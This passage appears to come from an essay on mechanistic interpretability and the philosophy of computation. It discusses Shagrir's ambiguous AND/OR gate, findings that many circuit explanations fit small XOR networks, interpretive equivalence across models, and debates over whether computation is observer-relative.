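A hidden unit that adds two binary inputs resembles Shagrir's gate. Its value h is 0, 1 or 2. A boundary between 0 and 1 makes it an OR unit, and a boundary between 1 and 2 makes it an AND unit. The rest of the network may rule out one of these readings. Suppose a second hidden unit is g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the output is y = h − 2g:

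| Inputs | h | g | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network computes XOR. Reading h as OR and g as AND is consistent, because the output is 1 exactly when OR is true and AND is false. If we read h as AND instead, both hidden units have the label 0 in the first two rows, where the outputs differ. This reading fails because the labels no longer determine the output.

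Méloux and colleagues examined how often only one explanation fits a network. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model for which the data allow only one set of parameters. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, and searched in two directions.

Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are sub-networks that still give every correct answer after everything else is deleted. They then tried to read each unit of a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into 0s and 1s. They kept the readings in which every unit's label followed from the labels of the units feeding it. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of units that could stand for its variables, and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They did not count a swap of 0 and 1 as a new explanation.

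The XOR network with 85 working circuits had 45,543 readings in all. Two algorithms passed on the same network, and they could be located in it in 159 ways. A network of this depth can fit 56 different XOR formulas built from AND, OR and negation, so these two were a small share of the candidates.

They then repeated the experiment with other random seeds, target gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect location, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

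Two explanations count as different here even if they place the same algorithm in different units, so the 45,543 readings are not 45,543 rival algorithms. A network might also compute XOR by two routes and add the results. Deleting either route would leave the other working, so both would pass as circuits, and the network would contain both. A circuit that works alone also need not be what the intact network relies on. The two algorithms that passed every interchange intervention are harder to explain away, because those tests ran on the whole network and the algorithms use different intermediate steps.

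It is hard to predict how this carries over to large models. Bigger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, probably because they had to use their few units more efficiently. A language model is very large and also performs many tasks, so these two effects could oppose each other. In a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers but still found 3,209 working circuits there. They add that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

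### Comparing interpretations by what could implement them

A researcher who can't tell which of several algorithms is right may still want to know whether two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every system that implements one also implements the other. They call this interpretive equivalence.

Shagrir's gates illustrate the definition. "AND with the boundary at 5 volts" and "OR with the boundary at 2.5 volts" both fit the original gate, but only the AND description fits the companion gate, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. Sun and Toneva interpret the results of Méloux and colleagues in the same way. When several algorithms fit one network, their sets of implementations overlap because each includes that network.

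Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, without needing a description of the algorithm. To compare networks A and B, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the task. They measure closeness by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. They then check how often two variants of A are closer to each other than to B, and do the same for B. If A and B share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be the closer pair only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If they are always the closer pair, the score is 0.

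They tested the score on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks. The score therefore reflected how much the procedures differed.

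For language models, they used indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes share one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. The scores mostly matched this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2. If a small Pythia model is equivalent to a large one, a researcher could study the small one instead.

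The method depends on knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a network may have many such circuits. The definition also depends on fixing how detailed the interpretations are and which maps are allowed. With unrestricted maps, the sets of implementations grow so large that they no longer distinguish algorithms. Within those limits, researchers can use the proposal to compare networks without first settling which description is correct, but they can't use it to decide whether to call Shagrir's gate AND or OR.

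### Function, representation and use

Philosophers have suggested several facts that might decide between AND and OR. The simplest proposal is to choose neither and say that the device computes only the three-valued function, because that function captures every difference the device responds to.

*Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021) discusses two versions of this idea. The philosopher Dewhurst identifies a computation by physical properties alone. The drawback is that two AND gates in the same phone would count as performing different computations if their voltages differed slightly. Coelho Mollo instead groups the physical values that a device treats alike, so on his view a gate that runs on water pressure can perform the same computation as one that runs on voltage. Shagrir's gate treats its three bands differently, so on his view it is three-valued.

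This works well for a gate but less well for a trained network. Almost any difference in an activation affects later layers at least slightly, so a description that keeps every difference that has an effect is nearly as long as the list of activations. Interpretability researchers want a shorter description, so they have to decide which differences to ignore.

*Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) identifies computational states by their functional properties, which a mechanistic explanation can specify without mentioning what the states mean. On this view, the gate's type depends on what it is connected to. If its output drives a motor that starts at 2.5 volts, it works as an OR gate in that machine, and if the motor starts at 5 volts, it works as an AND gate. Shagrir replies that the motor might also have three settings (stopped, slow and fast). Somebody would then have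 to decide whether slow movement counts as movement, so the original problem would arise again for the motor.

The nearest thing a trained network has to a function is the task it was trained for. The task often settles how to read the output, since the training labels determine which outputs count as "yes". It helps much less in interpreting the steps in between. In all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR network, the network's function is to compute XOR, so knowing the function doesn't help choose between them.

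Shagrir and Sprevak appeal to representation instead. Shagrir holds that the gate implements both AND and OR but typically computes only one of them, depending on what its voltages represent. For instance, if any voltage above 2.5 means that a sensor has detected smoke, the gate computes whether at least one of two sensors has done so. Dewhurst objects that an objective account of computation should not require representation. But Sprevak requires only that a state be about something, not that a thinking agent interpret it.

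To apply this to a network, a researcher would need evidence of what an activation represents that doesn't already assume one of the candidate algorithms. In the XOR example, h is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. If h represents anything, it represents the number of inputs that are 1. This supports the three-valued description, and treating h as OR loses the distinction between one input being 1 and both being 1. Representation might do more to decide between algorithms in a language model, whose activations can carry information about people, places or the grammar of a sentence. But an activation that carries information about one of these often carries information about several others.

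How people use an output could also select a reading. Fresco argues that the inputs and outputs of a computation may include real things outside the device, such as the objects an animal sees. Two email companies might install the same network, which scores messages from 0 to 1 by how likely they are to be spam. One company blocks everything above 0.5 and the other everything above 0.9. If use determines the computation, the same network computes a different function at each company.

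This is not absurd, since the same key can be a house key or a spare depending on who holds it. But interpretability researchers usually want findings that remain true when a model moves to a new application. How later layers use an activation is a better guide for that purpose, and researchers can test it by intervening. In the XOR network, the later layer ruled out the AND reading of h. Méloux and colleagues' experiments suggest that such tests often rule out some readings but seldom leave only one.

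### Whether several readings make computation observer-relative

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of freedom. It argues that physical processes become computation only when an experiencing agent, which Lerchner calls a mapmaker, divides them into a finite set of meaningful states. The paper uses this mainly to argue that running the right program could not produce consciousness, because computation would already require a conscious mapmaker.

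Lerchner grants that physics can supply steady states, such as a transistor that holds at 5 volts, but argues that it can't supply the decision to treat a range of voltages as one symbol. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has put both voltages in the same group. Lerchner extends the point to neural networks. Their vectors may look continuous, but a computer stores each entry as one of a finite set of numbers that engineers defined.

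The argument relies on the example of a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. Lerchner says the sequence could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a series of stock prices, or noise if the states were grouped more coarsely or finely. Nothing in the voltages favours one of these over the others.

Of the four readings, the melody and the stock prices differ only in the names they give to the same states. The backwards melody usually requires labels that change with time, unless the device never repeats a state, as Putnam assumed of the rock. For example, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with the notes G, G, G, E-flat. If 1 volt stands for G and 2 volts for E-flat, the device goes through 1, 1, 1, 2. To read this as E-flat, G, G, G, an observer would have to let 1 volt stand for E-flat at the first step and for G at the next. The reading as noise groups the states differently,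 and different groupings can lead to different predictions.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* answers Lerchner mainly by distinguishing between naming states and grouping them. A grouping, unlike a name, can be wrong about a system, because the effects it predicts may not appear when somebody intervenes. In Shagrir's gate, grouping low with high is wrong in this sense, whatever anyone calls the groups. The paper also relies on Chalmers's point that a mechanism, unlike a single run, determines what would happen from other starting points.

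This reply refutes the claim that all grouping is arbitrary, but it gives no reason to prefer AND over OR, since both groupings predict the gate's behaviour correctly. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* concedes that a system doesn't determine its own boundary, variables or set of interventions. It claims only that once a scientist has chosen these, and can defend the choices with evidence, the system's own transitions determine the right level of detail.

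One of the measures it recommends for this is effective information, which comes from work by Hoel. An analyst sets the inputs to every combination equally often and calculates how much information the output carries about them. For a gate without noise, this equals the average surprise of the output. The results for the two three-band gates are:

| | Three values | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
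|---|---|---|---|
| Shagrir's gate | 0.99 bits | 0.81 bits (AND) | 0.81 bits (OR) |
| Papayannopoulos and colleagues' gate | 1.39 bits | 1 bit (XOR) | 0.81 bits (OR) |

The measure ranks the three-valued description highest for both gates. It doesn't distinguish AND from OR in Shagrir's gate, but it ranks XOR above OR in the other. Anyone who applies the measure will get the same ranking, but someone had to choose the measure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* allows that other criteria may select other levels of detail, and that the choice among them depends on the theory a scientist is testing.

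Another objection to Lerchner's conclusion is that no single description has to be the correct one. In the 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, each treating as noise what the other treats as important, and both patterns can be real. By this standard, the gate contains both machines. The AND rule always predicts whether the output will be above 5 volts, and the OR rule always predicts whether it will be above 2.5. Putnam's labels for the rock fail the test because the analyst has to add a new entry for every new minute.

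Schweizer takes a related idea of Dennett's in the opposite direction. Dennett suggested treating something as having beliefs when doing so helps us predict it. Schweizer recommends a similar "computational stance" towards physical systems, in which discrete states are convenient fictions that people impose on continuous processes. A spring-driven clock can be described as a timekeeper, a thermometer or a doorstop, and no description is privileged. Unlike Lerchner, Schweizer sees no threat to science in this, because predictions based on a description chosen for a purpose can still turn out to be false.

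Not everyone who believes in real computation would accept such a relaxed view. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that positions like Schweizer's and Curtis-Trudel's, which appeal to explanatory perspective, are apparently not realist enough for the philosopher Egan. He adds that Egan has not yet explained how to treat cases like the gate.

Shagrir's gate gives little support to the view that its computation exists only for an observer. An observer chooses whether to put the boundary at 2.5 or 5 volts, but doesn't choose which gate results from each boundary. The two results are compatible because, as Shagrir points out, the three-valued table entails both. If one engineer calls the device an AND gate and another calls it an OR gate, both are right as long as they state their boundaries, but either would be wrong to deny that it is also the other kind of gate.

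For the XOR networks, too, a researcher who finds an algorithm with perfect IIA can report that the network implements it under a stated map. To call it *the* algorithm, the researcher would also have to show that competing algorithms fail the same test, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments they usually passed.
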